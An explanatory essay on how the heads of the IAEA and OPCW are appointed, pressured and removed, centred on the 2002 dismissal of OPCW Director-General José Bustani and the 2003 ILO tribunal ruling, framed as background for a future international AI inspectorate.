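# Political independence of the heads of international inspectorates, and what it means for inspecting AI

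## Verification bodies, their heads and the means of pressing them

A verification body, or inspectorate, is an international organisation that checks whether states comply with a treaty. Its staff read the declarations that governments file, visit sites, and analyse samples and records. Two bodies do most of this work in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each is headed by a Director-General, who sometimes has to report findings that are unwelcome to a powerful member state. That state's options for responding depend largely on rules that diplomats wrote in the 1950s for the IAEA and in the early 1990s for the OPCW. People who want an international inspectorate for advanced AI are now interested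 in these rules, because the United States and China would be both its most powerful members and the main countries it inspected.

### Who finds the facts and who decides

The IAEA began work in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that nobody turns the material under its supervision into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors compare a state's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find at its plants. On paper, the IAEA's Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" they need to do this. In practice, a state first negotiates a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA (2018) lists authorising such agreements among the main functions of its Board of Governors.

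The OPCW has a narrower task. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright and has 193 member states. OPCW inspectors watch states destroy the stocks they have declared, visit chemical plants and look into suspected attacks.

The OPCW and the IAEA divide the work in the same way. A secretariat of permanent staff, who work for the organisation and not for any state, finds the facts. The member states then decide what follows from those facts by voting in the governing organs. The OPCW has a Conference of all its members and a 41-member Executive Council; the IAEA has a General Conference of all its members and a 35-member Board.

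If IAEA inspectors conclude that a state has broken its undertakings, they report to the Director-General, who "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board" and so may not hold it back. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. But it has to act only on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so governments vote on whether there was a breach as well as on how to respond, even though the inspectors have already concluded that there was one.

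Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's secretariat reports to the Council any doubts about compliance that it could not resolve with the state concerned. The Council can then ask the state to fix the problem by a deadline, or it can refer the matter to the Conference. In grave and urgent cases, the Council takes the matter directly to the UN. Inspectors found Syria's declaration of chemical weapons neither accurate nor complete, and after Syria missed a deadline, the Conference suspended its voting rights in April 2021, according to the human rights group SNHR. In July 2026, with a new government in Damascus and weapons sites open to inspectors, the member states restored those rights, AP reported. Governments made both decisions, drawing on the inspectors' work.

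No state has a veto in any of these organs, but large states get seats more easily. The General Conference elects 22 of the IAEA Board's 35 members, and the outgoing Board chooses the other 13 from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, overall and by region. It can name the same states every year. On the OPCW's Council, 16 of the 41 seats go "as a rule" to the states with the biggest chemical industries in their regions.

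### How a Director-General gets the job, and may lose it

The two founding texts have similar rules for appointing a head, and differ most on how long one person may serve.

| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The Executive Council recommends, the Conference appoints | The Board appoints, the General Conference approves |
| Majority in the smaller organ | Two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes | Two-thirds of the votes |
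| Majority in the full membership | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting | Simple majority of those present and voting, unless the members set a higher bar |
| Term | Four years | Four years |
| Renewal | Once | No limit |
| Early removal | No clause | No clause |

A candidate for Director-General of the IAEA needs two-thirds of the Board's votes, although this rule does not appear in the Statute's article on the post. The Board decides by simple majority by default, but the Statute allows it to add questions to the list that need two-thirds. Yukiya Amano of Japan needed two-thirds when he first won the post in 2009, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit (NTI, 2021). If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so 12 members can block any candidate.

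"Present and voting" means that only yes and no votes count, so an abstention in the OPCW's Conference is not counted. In the Executive Council an abstention works like a no, because the threshold there is two-thirds of all members. If 120 states attend the Conference and 60 of them abstain, 40 of the remaining 60 votes carry the decision, which is about a fifth of the membership. A state can therefore win a decision that many members oppose by persuading them to abstain, without needing their yes votes.

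Most appointments involve no counted vote. The OPCW's Conference chose Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina by acclamation, according to the Acronym Institute's *New OPCW Director-General Appointed, July 25* (2002). China Daily reported that in November 2025 the Conference appointed the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior without objection, for four years from 25 July 2026. The IAEA Board appointed Rafael Grossi by acclamation in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*, and the General Conference approved him on 2 December, the day before he took office.

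A post filled by acclamation may still have been contested, because the real choice tends to be made earlier and in private. A notice from the IAEA (2005) describes months of informal consultations among Board members before the Board was due to appoint anyone. A government can block a candidate at that stage without casting a vote against them.

Unwritten conventions also affect who leads an inspectorate. The first head of the IAEA, Sterling Cole, was an American. According to InDepthNews, the members then decided that the next Director General should come from a neutral country because of the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. Two Swedes then ran the agency for 36 years, Sigvard Eklund for five terms and Hans Blix for four.

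The OPCW limits its head to eight years in office, while an IAEA head can serve for decades. It is hard to say which rule better protects a head from political pressure. Long service lets an IAEA head build up standing, but one who wants to stay must win governments' votes every four years. An OPCW head seeks renewal only once and has none left to lose in a second term, but may still have a later career to consider.

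Neither text has a clause on removing a Director-General before the term ends. A head can argue that the four-year term is therefore fixed, since the drafters provided no way to shorten it. A majority of states can reply that the power to appoint includes the power to dismiss, and at the OPCW they can add that the Conference has a general power to take decisions on any matter related to the Convention. On that second reading, states can dismiss a head without the Executive Council recommendation they need to appoint one. The OPCW's members acted on something like this reading in April 2002, when they dismissed their first Director-General, José Bustani. An international tribunal reviewed the decision the following year.

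The IAEA Statute is no clearer. The Director General works "subject to the control of the Board of Governors", a phrase that a hostile Board could interpret very broadly. The Statute mentions dismissal only once, in a paragraph on staff regulations that refers to "the staff". Elsewhere the same article names the Director General and the staff separately, so lawyers could argue about whether that paragraph covers the Director General.

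### The independence clauses

Officials and governments both make promises meant to prevent such pressure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General, the inspectors and other staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from any other outside source, and each member state must "not seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". The IAEA Statute contains both promises in nearly the same words.

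Both go back to Article 100 of the UN Charter of 1945, which binds the Secretary-General and the UN's staff as well as its members. The drafters of both texts copied it closely, but while the Charter makes UN officials responsible only to "the Organization", the OPCW's version makes its officials responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council, which are assemblies of governments. The Conference may issue guidelines to the secretariat, and the Council supervises its activities.

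The clauses therefore protect a Director-General from one government acting alone, but much less from a large group of governments acting through a vote. France may not tell the head of the OPCW what to write in a report, whereas two-thirds of the voting members may adopt guidelines on how the secretariat does its work. Neither text specifies when a guideline becomes an instruction about a finding.

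Enforcement is also weak. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute, which would in principle cover pressuring staff, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote. The OPCW's Conference can also act against breaches of the Convention, though it cannot expel anyone. Either way, governments would have to punish another government for something many of them do in milder forms. Both treaties also promise officials the immunities they need to work independently, but immunity from national courts doesn't stop member states from voting an official out.

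### Person, mandate and finding

"Independence" can mean at least three things, and a state can attack one of them while leaving the others alone.

The *person* in office is independent if no government can end their term early or make its renewal depend on what a report contains. The *mandate* is independent if the secretariat can open an investigation without permission from the suspected state or its allies. The *finding*, the secretariat's statement of what the evidence shows, is independent if it reaches the member states as the inspectors wrote it.

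Even a head who is secure in office can report little if the mandate is weak. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the secretariat cannot start an investigation by itself and that decisive action is up to the states. Governments can also narrow a mandate instead of refusing it. They may let inspectors establish that a chemical weapon was used but forbid them to identify who used it, which is called attribution and is usually the more damaging finding.

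Inspectors may succeed in releasing an unwelcome report even though their head then loses the job for it. A head can also stay in office for many years by never pressing an awkward point, which is harder to spot. Long tenure is therefore poor evidence of independence unless one knows what the secretariat reported in those years and whom it annoyed.

### The means of pressure

Governments that want a different head, a narrower mandate or a softer finding have a fairly short list of tools.

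- They can block an appointment or a renewal, for which a little over a third of the votes on the IAEA Board is enough.
- They can dismiss the head in mid-term, if they can assemble a majority and a legal theory.
- A large contributor can pay late, pay in part or threaten to stop paying.
- An intelligence service can listen to the head's calls or break into the secretariat's computers, and the OPCW (2018) told its members of several attempts on its own systems.
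- Officials and friendly media can discredit the head or the inspectors, so that a finding loses its force without anybody having to refute it.
- A government can impose sanctions on officials personally, for instance by freezing their assets or refusing them visas.
- States can veto or vote down the mandate, and where it depends on the UN Security Council, one of the five permanent members can do that alone.
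- A government can offer the head a next post, or its support in getting one, which gives an ambitious official a reason to be agreeable long before the term is over.

A state under investigation is entitled to comment on inspectors' reports. In August 2018, for example, Syria sent the secretariat a diplomatic note with comments on an interim report about a suspected chemical attack on its territory, as the OPCW told its Council that October. Inspectors who never had to answer objections would probably do worse work. A complaint belongs on this list when a government targets the official's job, money or reputation instead of the evidence.

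Withholding dues is the easiest way for a government to press an inspectorate, since it only has to do nothing. On 23 November 2026 Dallafior told the OPCW's Conference that about €20 million, a quarter of the budget, had not been received that year, and that she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). In an email to staff she blamed the "largest payer" without naming it. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the United States had not paid in full, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The weapons expert Greg Koblentz said that, as of October, the United States had paid 20 percent of the €17 million it owed. The unpaid €13.6 million is about two-thirds of the shortfall.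 Whether or not Washington meant it as pressure, the pause affects deployments to Syria, where inspectors have been finding undeclared weapons since late 2024. The treaty's own penalty takes effect slowly, because a member of the OPCW, like a member of the IAEA, loses its vote only once it owes two full years of dues.

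## The removal of José Bustani from the OPCW in 2002

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, which would have run until 2005. Bustani later reminded Secretary of State Colin Powell, in a letter that appears in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), that they had done so a year early and on the initiative of the United States. Powell had written in February 2001 to praise the organisation's accomplishments, and that May the American delegate publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work". In April 2002 the member states dismissed him at the request of the United States.

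### The demand that he resign

The United States first tried to remove Bustani quietly. From late January 2002, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it pressed Brazil to secure his departure, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). By Bustani's account, Brazil answered that it was satisfied with him and had no say over the future of an international official. On 18 February, an American diplomat told two of Bustani's aides that he should leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation. Bustani wrote to Powell three days later, offering to come to Washington at any time. On 28 February, the Americans asked him directly to resign.

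Bustani refused, and told foreign ministers that both approaches broke the Convention's independence clauses. One government had first treated him as an employee of Brazil and then tried to give him an instruction. More than a decade later, he recalled that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, had come to his office and given him 24 hours to resign, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. A State Department official gave Mother Jones (2002) a milder account, saying the government had offered Bustani "various opportunities to do the right thing". The official also said that Powell and the National Security Council had approved the removal, so Bolton was not acting on his own.

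The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and Bustani complained that it was threatening to withhold its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002), an informal account of a meeting on 18 March, describes a more explicit threat. Donald Mahley, the American representative to the OPCW, reportedly told American staff that the United States would pay nothing more for 2002 or 2003 if Bustani stayed, and that it was prepared to "bring the Organization down". The account is one listener's summary, not a transcript, but Mills wrote it on the day of the meeting, and it is consistent with what Bustani and the OPCW official reported.

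Bustani tried to persuade the members that they could afford to defy the American threat to withhold funding. He told them in April that the American contribution for 2002 was €12 million and that half of it had already arrived. He asked whether €6 million, or perhaps twice that if other countries also stopped paying, was too much to pay for an independent organisation. His figures covered only one year, but according to Mills, the threat also extended to the next year's dues, to voluntary contributions and to the money that the United States owed for inspections of its own chemical weapons sites. By then the European Union had told Bustani that he should resign for the good of the OPCW, because the Americans would not give way.

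### The no-confidence motion fails

The United States next put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council, which voted on 22 March. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reports that 17 members supported the motion, five opposed it (Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia), 18 abstained and one was absent. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes.

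Both sides claimed to have won. Bustani's spokesman announced that the Council had rejected the motion, according to Dawn's *US fails to oust chief of C-arms agency*. A State Department spokesman replied that the vote proved Bustani could no longer lead effectively. Baroness Symons, a British minister, called the result "a fairly telling list of votes" in the House of Lords, according to Hansard's *Chemical Weapons* (2002). Disarmament Diplomacy even wrote that the motion had passed, presumably because the yes votes outnumbered the noes by more than three to one.

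The Council had no power to dismiss Bustani, so a successful motion would only have embarrassed him. On the day of the vote the United States therefore requested a special session of the Conference, according to the OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the First Special Session* (2002). It needed a third of the 145 members to agree, and had their support by 9 April.

Moving the motion from the Council to the Conference also changed how votes were counted. Abstentions had helped to defeat it in the Council but would not count in the Conference, and under that rule the 17 votes of March would have been enough. On 2 April Bustani wrote to foreign ministers, warning that an abstention would help the motion against him and that governments that wanted him to stay would have to vote no. A week later his special assistant, Gordon Vachon, contradicted him by telling reporters that the Americans would need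 two-thirds of the entire membership.

### The American case and Bustani's reply

The Conference opened on the evening of 21 April. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) argued that the OPCW was in an acute crisis and that Bustani had caused much of it. He said problems with Bustani's management had come up at almost every one of the Council's 28 meetings. He accused Bustani of disdain for the Council, arbitrary treatment of staff, unrealistic budget proposals and a failure to match spending to income. He declined to give specific examples because he thought the deeper problem was a loss of responsibility and judgement. Some delegates reportedly booed him for giving so little detail.

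Washington had given more detail in early March, in a paper listing some thirty complaints. In it, American officials objected that Bustani had volunteered the OPCW for work on chemical terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had threatened punitive inspections of chemical plants in five countries that had criticised him. One official told Brugger that the last straw was an attempt to remove the deputy Director-General, John Gee of Australia.

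The charge of mismanagement was the easiest to check. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), published in October 2002 by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the secretariat had overestimated its income every year since 1997, partly by counting on dues from states that had not paid for years. It had also underestimated salaries. The OPCW ran a deficit of more than $2.8 million in 2000, and in 2001 inspectors completed 200 of 293 planned inspections. Outside auditors had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998, but the secretariat had not fully acted on their advice.

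That is fairly damaging to Bustani, who had told the members that no auditor had ever reported financial mismanagement, though he could still fairly say that nobody had found money missing or misspent. GAO also found that states with chemical weapons facilities owed the OPCW over $2 million for past inspections, including $1.4 million owed by the United States. Its auditors could not carry out the full management review that a senator had asked for, because officials at the OPCW and the State Department limited their access. The evidence therefore supports a charge of weak budgeting, for which Washington was partly to blame, but the complaints about staff and leadership remain largely untested.

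Trevor Findlay, who headed the London verification group VERTIC, came to a similar view at the time. He called the American campaign "ham fisted" and said the United States was partly to blame for the OPCW's financial problems. He also thought the organisation's management and openness "leave a lot to be desired", and that Bustani's fight to keep his post had done further harm.

Bustani defended himself in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), saying he was in trouble because he had treated all members alike. He had insisted that inspectors get the same access in every country and that governments not choose what inspectors could see. Early in his tenure, he added, one member state, which he did not name, had tried to make him hand over every inspection report, and he had refused. As for punitive inspections, he had already pointed out that an inspection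 plan needed four signatures, including those of his deputy and two directors. His only change to the 2001 plan had been to reduce the number of inspections in the United States.

Bustani also objected to the procedure. He had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States had rejected the offer. He argued that if the members dismissed him without one, any large contributor could then remove the head of any international body by announcing that it had lost confidence in them. Mahley denied that his government wanted to set a precedent.

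At the special session, Mahley read from a document, dated 5 April and delivered only to the United States, in which Bustani supposedly offered to give the deputy's post, then held by Gee, to an American of Washington's choosing if this made the session unnecessary. If the offer was genuine, it badly undercut his talk of independence. In a second *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (OPCW, 2002), delivered the next day, Bustani called the accusation slanderous and said that neither he nor his personal staff had known of any such document. It remains unclear who wrote the passages that Mahley quoted. They refer to Bustani in the third person, so an intermediary may have written them, with or without his approval.

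### Was Iraq the reason?

Iraq had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the UN inspectors who had left the country could not return. Bustani wanted Iraq to join, which would have obliged it to admit the OPCW's inspectors. He had suggested to the Security Council that this might end the deadlock. Many of his supporters concluded that the United States was removing him because successful inspections would take away an argument for war. Lord Rea put this theory to Baroness Symons in the House of Lords, and she rejected it. An unnamed State Department official called it "silly" and a sign of Bustani's "inflated ego".

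Yet the Americans had brought up Iraq themselves. In their March paper, they complained that Bustani had offered his inspectors to the UN agencies responsible for Iraq over member states' objections, and that he kept trying to involve the OPCW in a matter for the Security Council. GAO later listed attempted interference with the UN's Iraq inspections among the reasons the United States had given. Iraq was certainly one of the grievances, but there is dispute over how much it mattered, and whether Washington objected to a confusing second channel for inspections or to anything that might make an invasion harder to justify.

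The later testimony does not settle this. Bustani believes Iraq was the real reason, though he has said that Bolton spoke to him only about his management style. He has a personal interest in blaming Iraq, but he has been consistent about it since 2002. The Sun Journal pointed to a leaked British document showing that Prime Minister Tony Blair had agreed in April 2002 to join an eventual American attack on Iraq, two weeks before the members dismissed Bustani with British support. This makes the theory more plausible because the war was already under discussion, but it is not evidence that anybody connected the two decisions.

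There were other possible motives. In the meeting that Mills described, Mahley complained that Bustani had promoted a Russian at Gee's expense, making the Russian the likely internal successor, although Washington would never accept a Russian Director-General. He also mentioned anti-Americanism and said Bustani was seeking a role outside the OPCW's mandate, a phrase that could cover Iraq. Mahley was apparently speaking freely to his own nationals, but he would hardly have discussed war plans with them.

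Bustani said that Powell's letter of February 2001 had supported his efforts to bring "countries of proliferation concern" into the Convention. If it did, Washington changed its attitude to those efforts within a year even though Bustani's policy had stayed the same, which favours his explanation. Mahley maintained that Powell had praised only the organisation and that Bustani was quoting him out of context.

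### Could the Conference dismiss him?

Bustani also argued that the Conference had no right to vote on his removal, and the OPCW's Legal Adviser agreed. The adviser had reached that conclusion on 15 March, and delegates received the text in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002). The adviser reasoned that the Director-General's term was fixed, that no clause provided for his removal, and that members had to respect his independence until the term ended. Members could have replaced Bustani in 2000 by declining to renew his term, but they did not. His letter of appointment allowed him to resign, but the adviser found nothing that allowed the organisation to dismiss him.

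The adviser's argument is weakest where it infers security of tenure from independence. The adviser did not explain why a vote of the whole Conference, to which the Director-General is responsible, should count as improper pressure from a government. The adviser also belonged to the secretariat that Bustani headed, which gave Bustani's opponents a reason to discount the opinion.

To remove Bustani, the United States and 24 co-sponsors relied on the Conference's general power to decide any matter related to the Convention. Their proposal, which Bustani circulated in the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), gave only one ground for ending his appointment, a "lack of confidence" that put the organisation in jeopardy. It did not accuse him of misconduct, so the delegates did not have to decide whether any of the thirty complaints was true. Douglas Scott,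 a Canadian campaigner for disarmament treaties, told them that corruption, disobeying the governing organs or exceeding his powers might justify dismissal, but that the Americans had alleged none of these.

The day after the vote, Mahley set out the American theory more fully in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002). He compared the Conference to a company's shareholders and the Council to its board, and said that the Director-General "serves at their pleasure". This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that the case would set no precedent, because the theory would let members dismiss any head at any time without giving a reason. The ILO Administrative Tribunal, the Geneva court that hears complaints by staff of international organisations, ruled in Bustani's favour in 2003.

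### The vote of 22 April

The rules required the Conference to seek consensus for 24 hours before voting (OPCW press release, 2002). During that time, three ambassadors calculated that ending Bustani's contract would cost €217,335.12. The delegates then voted by roll call. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists each country's vote. Forty-eight states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against (Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia), and 43 abstained.

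Abstentions didn't count, so the decision needed two-thirds of 55 votes, or 37. The Americans won 48, which was 11 more than they needed but a much smaller share of any total that includes the abstentions.

| Group of states | Size | Share that voted for dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes or no | 55 | 87% |
| Voted yes or no, or abstained | 98 | 49% |
| Attended the session | 113 | 42% |
| All members of the OPCW | 145 | 33% |

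A third of the membership was therefore enough to remove Bustani as Director-General, and slightly more than half of the states that answered the roll call did not support the decision. With 48 votes in favour, 25 against would have defeated the motion, so the abstainers could have stopped it if 18 of the 43 had voted no.

Supporters of the motion included the United States, Japan, Australia, India and every member of the European Union except France, which abstained. No Latin American state voted for it. Brazil, Mexico and Cuba voted against it, while Argentina, Chile and seven other states in the region abstained. Brazil told the session that nobody had fully explored the possibilities of dialogue, in a statement that the Acronym Institute published.

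It is hard to know how many governments acted out of conviction. Britain's stated reason, published in Hansard (2002), was that Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members. This was slightly circular, since Britain had itself voted for the no-confidence motion. Brugger reported speculation that some states went along with the removal to protect the OPCW's funding. In *US Unilateralism*, the British MP Lynne Jones noted that India abstained in March and spoke strongly for Bustani, but voted against him a month later. She suspected deals behind the scenes.

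Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay other countries' overdue contributions in exchange for their votes. A State Department official said there was "absolutely nothing" to the stories. Several countries did reportedly settle their debts in the last days or hours before the roll call, which preserved or restored their right to vote. Two of the 113 states attending were absent for the vote, and another 13 do not appear in the roll call. One of the 13 was Moldova, a co-sponsor of the motion. Unpaid dues are a likely explanation for these omissions, because the Conference had just taken note of a list of members two full years behind on their contributions.

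Two days after the vote, the Conference's chairman, Heinrich Reimann of Switzerland, praised the OPCW under Bustani for "setting standards of excellence and equal treatment".

### The choice of a successor

Gee, whose job had been part of the dispute, ran the secretariat in the meantime. The Conference had wanted to appoint a new head by 10 June, but the Executive Council did not agree on a candidate until 16 July. It chose Rogelio Pfirter, a lawyer and career diplomat who was then Argentina's under-secretary for foreign policy. The Conference appointed him on 25 July for a full four-year term.

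The United States did not replace Bustani with an American or a national of a close ally. Mahley had told American staff in March that Washington had no candidate in mind and would accept another Latin American, even a Brazilian. According to Mills, Argentina's ambassador was already rumoured to be in the running. Argentina abstained in the vote that removed Bustani. An American official had told Brugger that, with Bustani gone, the United States would speed up payment of what it still owed.

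## The 2003 tribunal ruling and the legal protection of international officials

On 19 July 2002, José Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Three days earlier, the OPCW's Executive Council had agreed on Rogelio Pfirter as his successor. The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction in a letter of 2 July 1997 from Bustani, then its Director-General. The two sides exchanged written arguments for eight months, and neither asked for a hearing. Three judges decided the case in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*.

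### What Bustani asked for

Bustani asked the tribunal to quash the Conference's April 2002 decision, but he did not ask for his job back. He sought the pay he would have earned in the remaining three years and three weeks of his term. He also claimed €1 million for his suffering and promised to give that money to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries.

He argued, as the OPCW's own Legal Adviser had in 2002, that neither the Convention nor his contract allowed the members to dismiss him. The Council had already rejected a no-confidence motion, and in his view the Conference had no authority to hear an appeal. He also said that "lack of confidence" was too vague a charge to answer, and accused the Conference of misusing its authority by giving in to the American threat to withhold money.

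The OPCW replied that a lack of confidence in its head endangered the whole organisation, and that this was exceptional enough to justify ending his contract. It also had to explain why the members had renewed his term by acclamation, a year early, if they were unhappy with him. It said there had been no other candidate. Bustani answered that a year was plenty of time to find one, since by his count the members had needed only two months to replace him.

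### Could a staff court review a vote by governments?

Much of the judgment deals with whether the tribunal could hear the case. The OPCW said that Bustani had never been a member of its staff. Its regulations place staff under the authority of the Director-General, and its staff rules apply to people the Director-General has appointed, so they can hardly cover the Director-General. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had noticed the same gap in its own rules and in 1999 began writing the tribunal's jurisdiction into its head's contract, but the OPCW had not done this.

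The judges based their answer on the Convention's independence clause, which forbids "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" to take instructions from governments. Because the clause treats them all alike, the judges concluded that a Director-General is an international civil servant with the same right to go to court as other staff. They accepted that UNESCO had made its position clearer, but rejected the argument that heads of other organisations therefore had no remedy.

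The OPCW also argued that the tribunal may review only administrative decisions, and that the OPCW's highest political body had dismissed Bustani for political reasons. It cited an earlier case in which the tribunal had refused to judge a resolution by the governing conference of the International Telecommunication Union. The judges replied that a decision to end one official's appointment early is administrative "even if it is based on political considerations", whichever body makes it.

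The rest of the judgment depends on this point. If the tribunal could not review politically motivated dismissals, the head of an inspectorate could challenge a dismissal made for petty reasons but not one that a powerful government had arranged because of an unwelcome report.

OPCW staff normally have to appeal to an internal Appeals Council before they can go to the tribunal. Bustani would have had to appeal against the Conference to a council set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final decision. Both sides agreed that this made no sense. The OPCW suggested that he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead, but the judges held that an official could not be denied access to a court because the rules were unsuitable, and they accepted his complaint directly.

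### Fixed terms and "lack of confidence"

The judges rejected part of Bustani's case, finding that the OPCW had convened the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers to deal with problems in the secretariat. But they called the stated reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague". They were willing to assume that the majority agreed with the more specific American charges, but the dismissal decision mentioned only a lack of confidence. The judges therefore had to decide whether a vote of no confidence was enough to end a fixed term.

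The judges held that it was not. They reasoned that the independence of international civil servants protects the organisation as well as the officials, and that a fixed term helps secure the independence of a head. If the body that appoints a head could also end the term "in its unfettered discretion", the organisation's officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. The judges called this an unacceptable violation of the principles on which international organisations work, and noted that the Convention's own independence clauses express the same principles.

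The tribunal left room for one possible exception, that members might be justified in dismissing a head for grave misconduct. Since that would be a punishment, the accused must first be able to put a defence to "an independent and impartial body". Bustani had no such chance, although he had asked for an independent inquiry.

The tribunal suggested that members may dismiss a head, but only for a serious reason and after a fair procedure. This position falls between the Legal Adviser's view that the members could not dismiss a Director-General at all and the American view that they could do so at will.

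A drawback of this rule is that the weak budgeting American auditors found at the OPCW would probably not amount to grave misconduct. Members with well-founded complaints about a head's management would then have to wait for the term to end, which could take almost four years.

The tribunal decided the case on this ground and did not rule on Bustani's other arguments, including his claim that the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure. It did say that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request of the United States", a phrase that Stanič (2004) singled out in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*. But it left open whether a large contributor breaks the law by threatening to stop paying unless the organisation's head leaves.

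### Money, but no return to office

The tribunal set aside the decision to dismiss Bustani. It ordered the OPCW to pay his salary and benefits up to 12 May 2005, minus his representation allowance and whatever he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 in moral damages, a twentieth of what he had claimed, and €5,000 in costs.

Bustani did not return to office, even though the tribunal had voided his dismissal and almost 22 months of his term remained. He had not asked for reinstatement, and the tribunal did not order it. By then Pfirter had been Director-General for about a year, under a four-year appointment that nobody had asked the judges to review. Reinstating Bustani would have left the OPCW with two people entitled to one post. He would also have had to work with the 48 governments that had voted to remove him.

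The OPCW, rather than the governments that dismissed him, had to pay the damages. All its members fund it, including those that had opposed the dismissal. The United States, which funded 22 percent of the budget, would have paid about €11,000 of the €50,000.

### A limit on governments, or compensation for an employee?

Legal scholars disagreed about how much the tribunal had decided. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (Klabbers, 2004) asks in its subtitle whether the judgment was "constitutionalism in disguise". By constitutionalism, Klabbers roughly means putting legal limits on what international organisations may do. On this reading, the judges subjected a highly political decision to the rule of law by treating it as an administrative one, without admitting that this was unusual. Klabbers also pointed out that it is normally hard to challenge an organisation for exceeding its powers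 once its members have generally accepted what it did. Only seven states had voted against dismissing Bustani, so the members were unlikely to correct the decision themselves.

The Brazilian article *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* also reads the ruling broadly. It argues that the ruling consolidated the autonomy of international organisations, and it treats that autonomy as part of what makes them legal persons separate from their members.

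Another commentary, *Casenote*, is more reserved about the judgment. It argues that the head of an international organisation is an employee with a contract, but also has a "constitutional" role in the organisation's structure, with responsibilities that no ordinary employee has. It says the tribunal treated Bustani simply as an employee as far as it could, and only occasionally considered his wider role.

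That criticism is serious because the right rule for dismissing a head may depend on which role matters more. Many parliaments can remove a prime minister without proving misconduct, since the office depends on their confidence. If a Director-General is partly a political leader, governments can make a similar argument. But the head of an inspectorate also reports on the conduct of the governments that would be voting. In that respect the job is more like that of an auditor or a judge, who is usually protected from being dismissed by the people under scrutiny. The tribunal reached a result that suits an auditor but did not explain why that was the better comparison.

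The judges' reasoning supports the broader reading. They relied on general principles and on the Convention in annulling a decision of the OPCW's highest body, although they could have limited themselves to Bustani's contract, which contained no clause on early termination. According to Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, organisations generally understand independence as freedom from instructions by individual member states. Judgment 2232 goes further and also gives a head some protection against the governing body as a whole.

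In practice, though, the ruling had much the same effect as an award to an employee. A staff tribunal hears complaints by officials against their organisation. It cannot give orders to a government, and it can do nothing if the dismissed official accepts a settlement or decides not to sue. Governments determined to remove a head can treat the compensation as the price. The Conference had an estimate of the cost of ending Bustani's contract before it voted in 2002, and it went ahead. The judgment made another dismissal more expensive and harder to defend, but members could still vote for one in practice.

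### How officials came to have their own courts

The tribunal could annul a decision by member states because of a body of law that had developed since the 1920s. International organisations have immunity from national courts, so that a host country cannot control them through lawsuits. *International Administrative Justice* (Gulati, 2025) explains that this leaves their employees with effectively no national court to turn to, and that organisations therefore owe them an alternative. By some estimates there are now more than 30 staff tribunals.

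The League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, was founded in 1920 and at first let long-serving staff appeal to its Council, a committee of governments. According to *Towards a universal law governing the international civil service* (Morgan-Foster, 2026), only one official ever did. In 1925 the Council asked a group of experts about the case of an employee named Monod and followed their advice to pay him £750. Critics objected that a political body should not settle legal disputes, and in 1927 the League set up an administrative tribunal.

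The tribunal's last cases showed that a judgment gives officials little protection if governments refuse to pay. When war broke out in 1939, the League cut its staff and changed its regulations to make dismissal cheaper. Thirteen former officials sued, and in February 1946 the tribunal ruled for them. The League's finance committee replied that the tribunal had no right to question a legislative act of the Assembly, in which all members sat. The Assembly agreed, despite the reservations of seven governments, and never paid the awards. The OPCW made a similar argument in 2002 when it claimed that the tribunal could not review the Conference's decision.

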